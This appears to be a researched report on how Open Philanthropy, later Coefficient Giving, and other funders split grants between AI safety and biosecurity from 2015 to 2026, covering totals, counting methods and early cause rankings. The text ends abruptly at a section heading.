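# How philanthropic money has been divided between AI safety and biosecurity since 2015

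## The funders, the two causes and how grant budgets are set

AI safety and biosecurity both aim to prevent catastrophes. AI safety covers harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether people misuse it or a system acts in ways its developers did not intend. Biosecurity covers harm from pathogens, whether they emerge in nature, escape from a laboratory or are used in an attack. Governments and universities work on parts of both problems, but since 2015 a small group of private donors has paid for much of the work on the worst cases. Several of these donors support both fields.

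People in the field call these donors longtermist funders because the donors judge grants largely by their effect on civilization's long-run prospects. The label only partly fits some of them. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder in both fields, but it also funds malaria prevention and farm animal welfare.

### What each cause pays for

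AI safety grants pay for technical research, policy work and training. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), gave examples of all three in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. His technical staff funded benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of these benchmarks to help measure whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or creating a pandemic. Policy grantees worked on national policy, coordination between countries and forecasting, the specialty of the research group Epoch AI. Training money went to programs such as MATS, a mentorship scheme that takes on more than 100 aspiring safety researchers a year.

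Biosecurity grants buy more physical things than AI safety grants do. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists affordable respirators for healthcare staff and other essential workers, and far-UVC, ultraviolet light that can disinfect shared rooms. It also lists metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for. Grants also support DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what customers are requesting, so that nobody can simply buy the parts of a dangerous virus. Policy institutes receive money too, as do scientists warning against mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

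The kinds of work funders support within each cause change over time. In its 2026 biosecurity *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving put clean air and protective equipment among its core interests but moved sequencing and far-UVC to a list of things it was much less likely to fund. Grants recorded as "biosecurity" in 2017 and 2026 may therefore have paid for quite different work.

The two causes also overlap. The same 2026 call included a request for tests of whether AI models can help experts make dangerous pathogens, similar to work the AI staff funded in 2024. AI-bio grants, which fund work on biological dangers that AI makes worse, can appear under either cause.

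### Catastrophic biological risk

Longtermist funders focus on global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs), a narrower target than that of public health agencies. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a think tank, published the first working definition of the term in the journal *Health Security* in July 2017 (announced in *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition of Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*). It defines a GCBR as an event in which a biological agent, whether natural, deliberately released or escaped from a laboratory, could lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector together could not control. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths.

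Jaime Yassif, then Open Philanthropy's program officer for biosecurity, wrote one of the ten commentaries in the same issue. She argued that novel pathogens posed a particularly acute risk, especially ones that people could engineer in the coming decades, and said Open Philanthropy was therefore most interested in tools suited to such pathogens. Open Philanthropy was also funding the center's work on GCBRs, so it helped to shape the vocabulary of the field it was supporting.

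Yassif's colleague Claire Zabel (2017) set a higher threshold in a talk the same year. She said a biological event would threaten the long-term future only if it killed or severely impaired a larger share of humanity than either world war or the 1918 flu did. That could mean hundreds of millions or billions of deaths. Ebola and Zika fall far below that threshold. The Johns Hopkins center, by contrast, counted future flu pandemics and threats to food supplies among its possible GCBRs. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) uses a definition closer to Zabel's, covering events that could severely damage civilization and might jeopardize its long-term survival. The definitions share the idea of a biological event, whatever its origin, severe enough to do lasting damage to civilization.

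A funder who accepts Zabel's threshold will see almost no relevant work in biosecurity, even though a health ministry would consider the field busy. Zabel told her audience that most discussion in biosecurity concerned much smaller risks, and that talk of events with more than a million deaths had been "kind of taboo" until very recently.

### The funders

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective ones. GiveWell and Good Ventures wanted to look beyond proven charities, and at first called their joint project GiveWell Labs. They renamed it Open Philanthropy in 2014, and it became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

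For most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Berger put other donors' share of the funds it raised or directed in 2024 at about 15 percent, across all causes. Attracting more of these donors was a main reason for the new name, which Coefficient Giving (2025) announced in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*. At the same time, it turned its internal programs, including biosecurity, into funds that outside donors can join.

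The FTX Future Fund was briefly a rival in scale. It opened in February 2022 with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) set out its four-person team's plan to give at least $100 million that year and, in principle, up to $1 billion. Its areas of interest included AI, catastrophic biological risk, economic growth and relations between great powers. The team did not rank these areas and said its members disagreed about their order of priority. It also wanted to test "highly decentralized" ways of giving, starting with an open call for applications. In November 2022, as EA Forum's *Future Fund* noted at the time, FTX fell into a severe financial crisis, which ended the fund.

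Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund makes grants in rounds, using what it calls the S-process. Trusted individuals called speculators can approve a quick grant, which guarantees the applicant a place in the next full round. A panel of recommenders then evaluates the applications, guided by Tallinn's written priorities. The recommenders change from round to round, so the mix of causes can change too.

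People with less to give can use pooled funds, which combine many donations and leave the choice of grants to specialists. From 2017 the best-known example was the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 mostly small grants. Its host, EA Funds, is closing it in 2026 and opening a Transformative AI Fund, which for now will support biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, typical grants run from $10,000 to $150,000, a size that many institutional funders do not handle. EA Funds argues that individual donors tend to find the most visible organizations, which are often the ones that least need more money. This argument favors its own funds, though it acknowledges that some well-connected donors can do better by themselves. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for philanthropists, points donors who care about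 pandemics to the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund.

### Choosing a cause

Open Philanthropy chooses causes before it chooses grants, and it judges causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little others already spend on the problem. Tractability is how much difference a funder's money can make.

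Coefficient Giving uses lead poisoning as an example. The problem is important because it causes around 1 million deaths a year, similar to the toll of malaria or tuberculosis. Before Coefficient Giving and its partners set up a dedicated fund in 2024, philanthropists spent $10–15 million a year on it, or $10–15 per death. This was less than 1 percent of the funding for malaria or tuberculosis, which implies that those diseases received more than $1,000 per death. The example of tractability comes from Bangladesh, where researchers found high levels of lead in turmeric in 2019, the food safety authority took action, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30 percent.

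The comparison matters because a donor controls only the marginal dollar, the next one given to a cause. Where few others have spent anything, the cheapest fixes may still be unfunded, so the next dollar can do far more than the average dollar does in a crowded field. But it may do very little if the field is empty because nobody knows what would work. Berger acknowledged that a near-total lack of funding can signal "great promise but also great uncertainty".

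Cost-effectiveness is hard to calculate for AI safety and biosecurity because nobody can count the deaths from a catastrophe that has not happened. For goals such as making a global catastrophe from bioterrorism less likely, Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants "less illuminating", and its staff rely more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. Definitions of neglectedness also differ. The 2025 announcement defines it by philanthropic money alone, while Berger defines it by attention from others, "especially other philanthropists". A cause on which governments spend heavily could therefore count as neglected under the first definition but not the second.

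In *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (2014), co-founder Holden Karnofsky described how staff looked at many causes briefly, studied some at medium depth, and planned deep investigations of the strongest candidates before committing. He also wanted people with relevant experience to criticize the reasoning. Good Ventures made some early grants largely to learn what giving in a field would look like.

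### From a cause to a grant

After choosing a cause, Open Philanthropy puts someone in charge of it. A generalist on staff can learn a field that has few organizations, but for other fields Open Philanthropy looks for a specialist. In *Program Officer, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*, it advertised for "a recognized expert in the field of biosecurity" to be its founding program officer. Yassif led the biosecurity program before she moved to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, according to her NTI biography (2021).

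Setting the budget is the least visible step. When Berger announced a new program on economic growth in poorer countries, he said that its incoming program officer would direct at least $30 million over three years, so a budget can be tied to a particular job. Coefficient Giving also divides its resources among several worldviews, or sets of values, before dividing them among causes. Within a budget, staff need a funding bar, which is the lowest expected value per dollar at which they will make a grant. A higher bar means fewer grants, even when money is available.

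Program officers then have a good deal of freedom. Helen Toner, who managed the grant process at the time, explained the reasoning in *Our Grantmaking So Far*: if many people have to understand the case for each grant, the organization will end up with grants that are easy to explain. A March 2017 addition to her post set out a "50/40/10 rule". Senior staff should understand and agree with at least half of an officer's grantmaking. Up to 40 percent can be grants they could imagine supporting if they knew more. The last 10 percent is at the officer's discretion, subject to basic checks.

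The officer's case for a grant to the Johns Hopkins center, for example, relied on one expert's view of the organization and a gap in the field, with no estimate of lives saved per dollar. Yassif considered the center among the best US organizations in biosecurity. Open Philanthropy wrote that it knew of little independent policy research in the field and almost none on global catastrophes, and the grant was meant to give the center more capacity and independence to fill those gaps.

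Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how it currently makes grants. An investigator talks to a possible grantee and, if senior staff are interested, spends one to three months on the details, or four to six for complicated grants. Senior staff usually decide within two weeks. Coefficient Giving then sends a recommendation to a funding partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which does its own legal checks and formally decides whether to pay.

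That last decision almost never changes the outcome, since more than 99.5 percent of the grants that staff conditionally approved have been funded. Donors have their influence earlier in the process. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, and Berger wrote that the spread of grants across causes had never perfectly reflected the leadership's "unconstrained recommendations", and reflected them less by 2025 than before. The grant record therefore shows what staff recommended within limits that donors helped to set.

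Staff time limits grantmaking as well as money, and is often the tighter limit. Toner wrote of "scarce staff capacity" when grantmaking was just beginning. About a decade later, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* named staff time as the main limit on its impact. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post recruiting for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, estimated that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account. Recruitment posts have a reason to make a job sound important, but Toner made the same point without advertising a job. If these sources are right, a cause's budget partly reflects how many capable grantmakers it has, and money that one cause fails to spend does not automatically pass to the other.

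### The questions about the split

We first need to know how much each cause received, which depends partly on how grants are counted. Award-year counting, for instance, records all of a multi-year grant in the year the funder awarded it, which can make giving look high one year and low the next. To explain the division, we also need to know how Open Philanthropy ranked the two causes in 2015 and 2016, and whether a smaller risk should get a smaller budget at all.

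Other questions are how much each field depends on a single donor and how the collapse of FTX affected both, through grants that never arrived and through clawbacks, in which a bankruptcy estate demands the return of money already paid out. Another is whether AI safety crowded out biosecurity, meaning that biosecurity received less than it would have if nobody had funded AI safety. A fall in biosecurity's share of funding can't answer this, because a cause's share can shrink while its budget grows.

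## How much Open Philanthropy gave to each cause, and how the counting changes the answer

Open Philanthropy gave about three times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity between 2015 and 2025, roughly $855 million compared with more than $260 million. AI safety's share of the combined funding rose from about two-thirds in the years up to 2023 to about 85 percent in 2024 and 2025.

These are estimates because the available totals use different definitions and end on different dates. The table's last column lists what each row covers, and a dash means that year has no separate biosecurity total or no comparable share.

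| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity | AI's share of the two | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2M | $0.3M | 80% | One grant in each field |
| 2016–2023 | about $335M | about $165M | 67% | Grants labeled AI; biosecurity total minus other years |
| 2019 alone | $40M | $41M | 49% | All donors in effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy |
| 2022 alone | at least $72M | – | – | Grants labeled AI |
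| 2023 alone | $46M | – | – | Grants labeled AI |
| 2024 | $168M | $30M | 85% | Official totals, including AI field-building |
| 2025 | $351M | $65M | 84% | Official totals, including AI field-building |
| 2026 | over $1B expected for the year | over $150M by about September | – | Official totals |

The AI figures up to 2023 come mainly from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a guide for people seeking grants. Based on a review of Open Philanthropy's grants database, it gives a total of about $336 million for AI, apparently up to the end of 2023.

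Biosecurity received about $165 million over the same years, assuming the total on Coefficient Giving's biosecurity fund page runs to the end of 2025. That total is more than $260 million over more than 140 grants, and Coefficient Giving committed $95 million to biosecurity in 2024 and 2025 together. The total can't include most of 2026, because Coefficient Giving committed more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of that year. Subtracting that as well would leave about $15 million for the nine years before 2024, which is less than a single grant to Johns Hopkins in 2019.

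Open Philanthropy's official totals begin in 2024. They cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", which is broader than the earlier count of only grants with the AI label. Some of the increase from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024 therefore comes from the change of definition.

Lower totals of about $543 million for AI and $283 million for biosecurity also circulated in 2026. The AI figure can't be complete, because the official totals for 2024 and 2025 alone add up to $519 million, which would leave only $24 million for the previous nine years. The biosecurity figure is plausible for a count made early in 2026. Biosecurity's share is 34 percent by these totals, but about 23 percent by the fuller totals to the end of 2025.

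### Two grants from 2019

Large grants often last several years, so the choice of year can decide which cause appears to be ahead. For example, Open Philanthropy made two large grants that are usually dated to 2019. It gave Georgetown University about $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that studies AI and other technologies for policymakers, and gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security about $20 million.

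Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* describes the Georgetown award as a five-year grant, which averages $11 million a year. It also lists the award as the largest AI recommendation of 2018, so a count by recommendation date puts the whole sum a year earlier than a count that dates the grant to 2019.

The Johns Hopkins center's previous grant, $16 million in 2017, ran for three years. If the 2019 grant had the same term, it came to about $6.7 million a year. The next table gives the split for these two grants alone, including the split if the 2019 Johns Hopkins grant lasted five years.

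| Method | AI in 2019 | Biosecurity in 2019 | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both grants in full in 2019 | $55M | $20M | 73% |
| Both in full, with CSET in 2018 | $0 | $20M | 0% |
| Spread over five years (CSET) and three years (Johns Hopkins) | $11M | $6.7M | 62% |
| Both spread over five years | $11M | $4M | 73% |

Spreading the grants over their terms makes a modest difference here, and none if the two have the same term. Counting the CSET grant a year earlier or later makes a much larger difference, even though the grant itself is the same.

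The same problem affects the full-year total. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, of about $40 million for AI in 2019. The estimate covers donors across effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others. It ranks AI fourth among all causes, behind global health at $185 million, farm animal welfare at $55 million and biosecurity at $41 million.

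The $40 million total for AI in 2019 is less than the $55 million CSET grant alone, so 80,000 Hours must have spread that grant over several years, placed it in another year or left it out. If it spread both the CSET and Johns Hopkins grants over their terms, counting them in full in 2019 would raise AI to $84 million and biosecurity to about $54 million, giving AI 61 percent of the combined total. If it instead counted the Johns Hopkins grant in full and put the CSET grant in 2018, moving the CSET grant to 2019 would raise AI to $95 million and leave biosecurity at $41 million, giving AI 70 percent.

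In one published count for 2019, biosecurity received only about $1 million more than AI, and only because most of CSET's money fell outside that year. It is safer to call 2019 a tie on that count and a clear lead for AI when grants are counted in full in the year they were awarded.

Award-year counting shows what a funder decided in a given year, while spreading gives a better idea of what the grantees could spend. The choice of method matters a lot for AI because a few very large grants account for much of the money. In the database count, the median AI grant was about $257,000 and the average was $1.67 million.

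### Which label a grant carries

A mistake about labels can change the result even more than the choice of year. *Historical EA funding data* (2022) is a spreadsheet of public grants by funders in effective altruism. In August 2022, a reader added up Open Philanthropy's grants for that year and found $14.4 million for biosecurity and only $1.8 million for AI. The AI total seemed to be a single award for machine learning fellowships.

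The spreadsheet's author replied that Open Philanthropy's labels were misleading. "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" was part of a broader category called "Longtermism", and the downloadable file kept only one label for each grant. A March 2022 grant of more than $13 million had both labels on the website but only the broader one in the file. The amount and date match a grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on AI trends.

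Biosecurity appeared to lead only because the earlier version of the record was missing AI labels. A later version, with those labels restored, contains about $42 million in AI grants from the first half of 2022. With biosecurity held at the same $14.4 million, AI's share of the combined total rises from 11 percent to 75 percent.

Grants that build a field are harder to assign to a cause. Open Philanthropy labeled at least 47 grants from 2022 as AI grants, worth about $72 million. It spent almost exactly the same amount that year under another label, for growing the effective altruism community with the long-term future in mind. Some of that money clearly served AI safety, such as $2 million for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI's possible effects. Other grants paid for office space, scholarships and a science quiz. Counting the whole category as AI would overstate AI's 2022 total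 by doubling it, but leaving it all out would miss part of what Open Philanthropy spent on training AI safety researchers.

Open Philanthropy's later grant categories had the same problem. Longterm Wiki's *ERA* records a 2025 grant of about $2.3 million for two research fellowships on risks from advanced AI and a conference on technical AI governance. But Open Philanthropy filed the grant under capacity building for global catastrophic risks.

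Science grants create a similar counting problem for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy used a separate category for science that supports biosecurity. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a later update by a different author, counts that category alongside the main biosecurity label. Searching only for the main label misses these grants and understates biosecurity funding.

Grants for work on biological risks from AI can be counted as either AI safety or biosecurity. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on these risks and on early warning of pandemics, has received money under both headings. A list of biosecurity grants from Open Philanthropy includes $3.4 million for SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for new pathogens by sequencing. In March 2025, the AI program paid SecureBio $37,000 to measure how a group of experts performed on a virology test, according to Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio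 — AI Benchmark Improvements*. The group's result would give researchers a better comparison for AI models than the results of virologists working alone.

The biosecurity list also contains a grant with the AI label, $2.3 million to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks. This grant makes up about 7 percent of the roughly $34 million across the list's 25 grants.

Counting AI-bio grants as biosecurity would raise biosecurity's share of the 2024 money from 15 percent to at most 28 percent, leaving AI with more than twice as much. This upper limit counts as biosecurity everything spent that year on the technical AI safety team's benchmarks for AI agents, which Berger puts at roughly $25 million. Some of the benchmarks cover help with creating a pandemic, but they also tested other abilities, so 28 percent is far too high.

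### Grants missing from the database

Open Philanthropy's public grants database has become less complete. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts $63.6 million in grants for AI in 2024, while the official total is $168 million. Biosecurity's $30 million is 15 percent of the two causes' combined funding using the official AI total, and 32 percent using the lower figure.

One reason for the gap is that the database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Berger said Open Philanthropy didn't want to take undue credit for these donors' grants or have them confused with grants from Good Ventures. He was considering retiring the database because it nearly duplicated the one Good Ventures publishes. But other donors supplied only about 15 percent of the 2024 money across all causes, so unless they gave unusually heavily to AI, leaving them out can't explain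 a gap of more than 60 percent. Most of the gap is probably due to late publication and the wider official definition.

Figures for technical AI safety are easier to compare because the category is narrower. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put these grants at $46 million for 2024, while the database at one point showed $28 million.

Delays affected the 2025 figures even more. The first version of the 2025 *Historical EA funding data* suggested that effective altruist grantmaking had declined steadily since 2022. Readers pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing up to half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. The author added fuller figures, withdrew some of the original conclusions and warned that the new numbers for 2024 and 2025 were not comparable with those for earlier years.

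By 2026, the public grant records were largely up to date. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to funders, counted 226 public grants for 2025, worth about $400 million. The official total was $351 million, possibly lower because the guide's count included a second fund for global catastrophic risks. Using the higher total would reduce biosecurity's share only slightly, from 16 percent to 14 percent.

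Whether biosecurity lost share to AI safety also depends on how AI safety is defined. If only technical research counts, Coefficient Giving's numbers show AI's share growing from 61 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2025. In its official totals, which include more kinds of AI work, AI's share stayed at about 85 percent.

Adjusting for inflation matters less. The 2025 *Historical EA funding data* converts older grants into 2025 dollars, which increases their value. This doesn't change the split within a year, because both causes' grants rise by the same percentage. It slightly raises biosecurity's share of the cumulative total, because more of biosecurity's money than AI safety's, as a proportion, came in earlier years.

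### The first grants, 2015 and 2016

Open Philanthropy made its first biosecurity grant before its first AI grant. In April 2015, it gave $300,000 to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a group of former officials and experts who reviewed US defenses against biological threats. In August, it gave about $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for research on reducing risks from AI. By the end of the year, it had given four times as much to AI as to biosecurity.

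Both grants were small by Open Philanthropy's standards. In June 2015 it gave $25 million to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in poverty. The biodefense panel received less that year than even a group working on the governance of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

Open Philanthropy filed no grants under AI or biosecurity in the first three months of 2016. It gave the Future of Life Institute another $100,000 in March but filed that grant under global catastrophic risks in general, so a count of only the grants labeled AI would leave it out.

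### The large institutional grants, 2017 to 2019

In 2017 Open Philanthropy began making grants large enough to support whole institutions. It awarded $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, and $16 million to the Johns Hopkins center. Both grants ran for three years, so AI received 65 percent of their combined total whether we count both in full in 2017 or spread them over their terms.

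The OpenAI grant also shows how far awards can differ from spending. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism movement, estimated that total spending on AI safety in 2017 was about $9 million. Open Philanthropy's award to OpenAI was more than three times as large.

Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program was quiet in 2018. Karnofsky reported grants to the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Blue Ribbon panel, but said the program had "largely been in transition" while it waited for a new program officer. The AI total for 2018 depends heavily on whether we include the grant to CSET, the largest AI award that year. Without it, biosecurity could conceivably have received more than AI. But neither cause would have received an especially large amount, so the difference between them would not tell us much.

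Open Philanthropy decided in the same year to hold more money in reserve while it worked on its priorities. Karnofsky expected to eventually recommend large sums for work on the long-term future, but thought this work was "generally less shovel-ready" than work with nearer-term benefits. Modest grant totals in these years therefore don't mean Open Philanthropy expected to keep either budget small.

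### The pandemic years and AI's uneven growth, 2020 to 2023

COVID-19 does not seem to have brought a lasting increase in Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants. The 2025 *Historical EA funding data* gives a quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants, in which AI funding had risen while funding for other catastrophic risks was about the same as over the previous five years or so. The breakdown relied on the incomplete database, so it may have missed some growth. But Coefficient Giving's official figure for 2024, $30 million, is also below the $41 million that 80,000 Hours counted for 2019, although that estimate included other donors.

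AI funding grew unevenly. In 2021 the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, received $11 million to spend over five years. The full amount counts toward 2021 if grants are recorded in the year they were awarded, but only $2.2 million does if the grant is spread evenly over the five years.

In 2022, three awards made up more than half of the $72 million in grants labeled AI. Open Philanthropy gave $14.5 million to a set of projects on aligning deep learning systems, $13.3 million to the MIT research and $10.7 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. The total fell to $46 million in 2023, so in the public database, the rapid growth of AI funding did not begin immediately after ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention in 2022.

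### The official totals for 2024 and 2025

The biosecurity program was spending much less by this point. Its larger grants in 2024 and 2025 included $6.5 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute, and $5.1 million to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which had received the program's first grant under an earlier name, got $4.6 million in 2025. That was about 15 times its 2015 grant, but less than half of what Redwood Research had received from the AI program in 2022.

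AI commitments rose by 109 percent in 2025 and biosecurity commitments by 117 percent, so biosecurity's share hardly changed. But the dollar increase was much larger for AI, at $183 million compared with $35 million for biosecurity.

Technical AI safety grew fastest among the categories with separate totals. After an open request for proposals, Coefficient Giving awarded $157 million across more than 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024. Its chief executive wrote that better AI models had made safety experiments more practical, so the main limits on progress had become money and talent rather than a lack of useful research directions.

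Some recipients grew substantially after their first grants. MATS started with $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By early 2026 it had a few dozen full-time staff and was running several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. Early totals therefore understate how much some small grants mattered, since they helped create organizations that could later use much more money.

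### The biosecurity call of April 2026

In April 2026, Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team announced its own open call, saying it wanted to "spend more and spend faster" because AI and biotechnology were making the risks more urgent (Coefficient Giving, 2026). The team expected to direct more than $100 million in 2026, at least 50% more than in 2025.

Applicants had until May 11 to send an expression of interest of up to 500 words. The team planned to reply by the end of June and then spend one to two months investigating the proposals it selected. It especially wanted applicants who would judge themselves by a concrete real-world result.

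The Coefficient Giving call covered four kinds of work:

- Suppressing transmission means stopping people from breathing in pathogens. Suggested projects included finding household fabrics that could replace air filters, building a cheap monitor for particles inside respirators and persuading philanthropists to pay for stockpiles of protective equipment.
- Technical safeguards and governance would make it harder for terrorists, states or AI agents to acquire biological weapons. Suggested projects included hiring a team to test whether a well-resourced group could get around AI companies' protections.
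- Policy work would seek, among other things, enforceable rules for screening orders of synthetic genes and government stockpiles of reusable respirators.
- Field-building could include a fellowship for computational biologists or a program that matches co-founders.

In the second category, grants on AI and biology, the biosecurity team was mainly interested in rigorous tests of dangerous AI abilities and safeguards that would hold up as AI improved. The AI program had funded similar work in 2024 and 2025. If the biosecurity team paid for more of it in 2026, part of the growth in biosecurity funding came from a change in which team paid for AI-bio work.

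By about September, the biosecurity program had committed more than $150 million for the year, well above the minimum the team had expected in April and more than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

### AI's billion-dollar year

AI giving grew even more in dollar terms. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff could choose to spend their time creating new organizations that would grow later. By about September, it expected to commit more than $1 billion. It reported committing $352 million to AI in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

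A large part of the increase came from one award, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, to expand rigorous work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The grant was eight times the size of the 2019 Johns Hopkins grant, one of the largest in biosecurity before 2026, and about as much as all biosecurity commitments in the first eight months of the year.

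Other large AI awards will last several years. Grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. If each grant is counted in the year it was awarded, these two add about $138 million to the 2026 total. Spreading them evenly over their terms would put about $58 million in the first year, so some of the apparent surge is money for 2027 and 2028.

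The final split for 2026 depends on the rest of the year's grants. If AI reaches $1 billion, biosecurity's share will be about 13 percent if it receives nothing after September, or about 17 percent if it keeps up its earlier pace and reaches about $200 million. A 17 percent share would be close to biosecurity's share in 2024 and 2025, even though its annual budget would be more than six times as large as in 2024.

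## Why biosecurity was ranked first in early 2015 and AI overtook it within a year

AI's large lead in funding would have been hard to predict from Open Philanthropy's early rankings. In March 2015 its staff ranked biosecurity first among global catastrophic risks and put AI in a second group. Six months later the two causes shared the top spot, and by spring 2016 senior staff were spending more time on AI than on any other cause. AI rose because staff resolved most of the doubts that had kept it in the second group, not because they lost confidence in biosecurity.

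### The 2014 rankings

Open Philanthropy, then a project inside GiveWell, began by looking briefly at risks ranging from asteroids to nuclear war. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (2014) listed three leading candidates in his order of preference: biosecurity, geoengineering and AI.

All three involve dangers that people create. Berger worried less about natural hazards because humanity has survived them for several hundred thousand years. If humanity had faced a 10 percent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving 30 such periods would have been about 4 percent (0.9^30), so the true natural risk is probably much lower. He acknowledged that this reasoning could be biased, since only a species that survived can look back on its record. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI have no comparable record. Berger guessed that each of his three candidates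 might carry at least a 1 percent risk of extreme harm over the next 50 to 100 years, but he called these risks very difficult to quantify.

Berger was least sure about AI. Most academic AI researchers did not seem worried about powerful autonomous systems, and he was inclined to defer to them. If Open Philanthropy took up the cause, he expected it to spend less on it than on the other two causes. Karnofsky added a note to the same post saying he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. He thought the stakes could justify the work even if it had a low chance of helping, and he suspected researchers were inactive because nobody had examined the problem properly.

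Staff divided their time in line with Berger's ranking for the rest of the year. In a later 2014 update, GiveWell reported that Howie Lempel, who led the work on catastrophic risks, was studying biosecurity and geoengineering in relative depth and AI in less depth.

### The March 2015 case for biosecurity

In March 2015, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* named biosecurity "our top priority" among these risks. The case had four main premises.

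One reason biosecurity ranked first was the size of the threat. Open Philanthropy staff thought biological threats were more likely than anything else on their list to cause a massive global disruption, with the possible exception of AI. They had little hard evidence for this. *Biosecurity*, Open Philanthropy's January 2014 investigation, relied mainly on conversations with four people who knew the field, and staff had found no systematic estimates of the risks. They guessed that natural pandemics were the largest current threat. The 1918 flu, the worst pandemic of the previous century, killed about 50 million people. They expected engineered pathogens to become a much larger danger as the technology spread and took less training to use. But they listed as an open question how far biological threats already counted as a global catastrophic risk. The ranking therefore depended on a judgment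 about future technology, as the case for AI did.

There are better figures for the second premise, that philanthropists were spending little on biosecurity while governments were spending a lot. The US government spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biosecurity in 2012, although less than 10 percent of that went to programs devoted only to biosecurity. The Sloan Foundation spent $44 million between 2000 and 2010, then left the field. Staff knew of only one funder with a dedicated program, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which appeared to have spent about $1.5 million in 2011. Other foundations, including Gates and Rockefeller, had paid for related work on disease surveillance, so the philanthropic total depends on what counts as biosecurity.

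Open Philanthropy hoped that recipients of its small grants could improve how governments spent their much larger budgets, so billions of dollars from the US government didn't put staff off biosecurity. They did worry that $10 million from Elon Musk might leave too little for them to do in AI, because it would pay for the same kind of research grants that Open Philanthropy might make. The weak point in this reasoning is that government spending is hard to redirect, and in 2014 staff did not yet have a strong sense of which projects a new donor should support.

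They also weren't sure how long the gap would last. The Ebola outbreak in West Africa had drawn attention to the field, and they could not predict whether the attention would bring in much new money. Still, they said they would be surprised if other funders soon paid for most of the promising work.

The third premise was that some projects would help against natural outbreaks as well as engineered ones. Such projects could produce visible benefits within a few years, which would make them easier to sustain than work that helps only in a rare catastrophe. GiveWell also saw a danger in this, because quick results can draw a program away from its long-term purpose. Comparing projects with very different time horizons would be difficult as well.

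That difficulty was part of the fourth premise, that biosecurity suited a full-time specialist. A biosecurity funder can work through governments, international bodies, nonprofits or companies, at any level from a city to the whole world. Staff thought only someone who knew the field well could choose among so many options. They considered AI and most of the other risks better suited to generalists who could look for good grants in several areas at once.

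The March 2015 ranking partly reflected what Open Philanthropy planned to do next. It wanted to make at least one "big bet" within six months, meaning either a full-time hire or a grant of $5 million or more, and a hire made the most sense in biosecurity. Biosecurity could therefore rank first even if biological risks were no greater than those from AI.

### Why AI was in the second group

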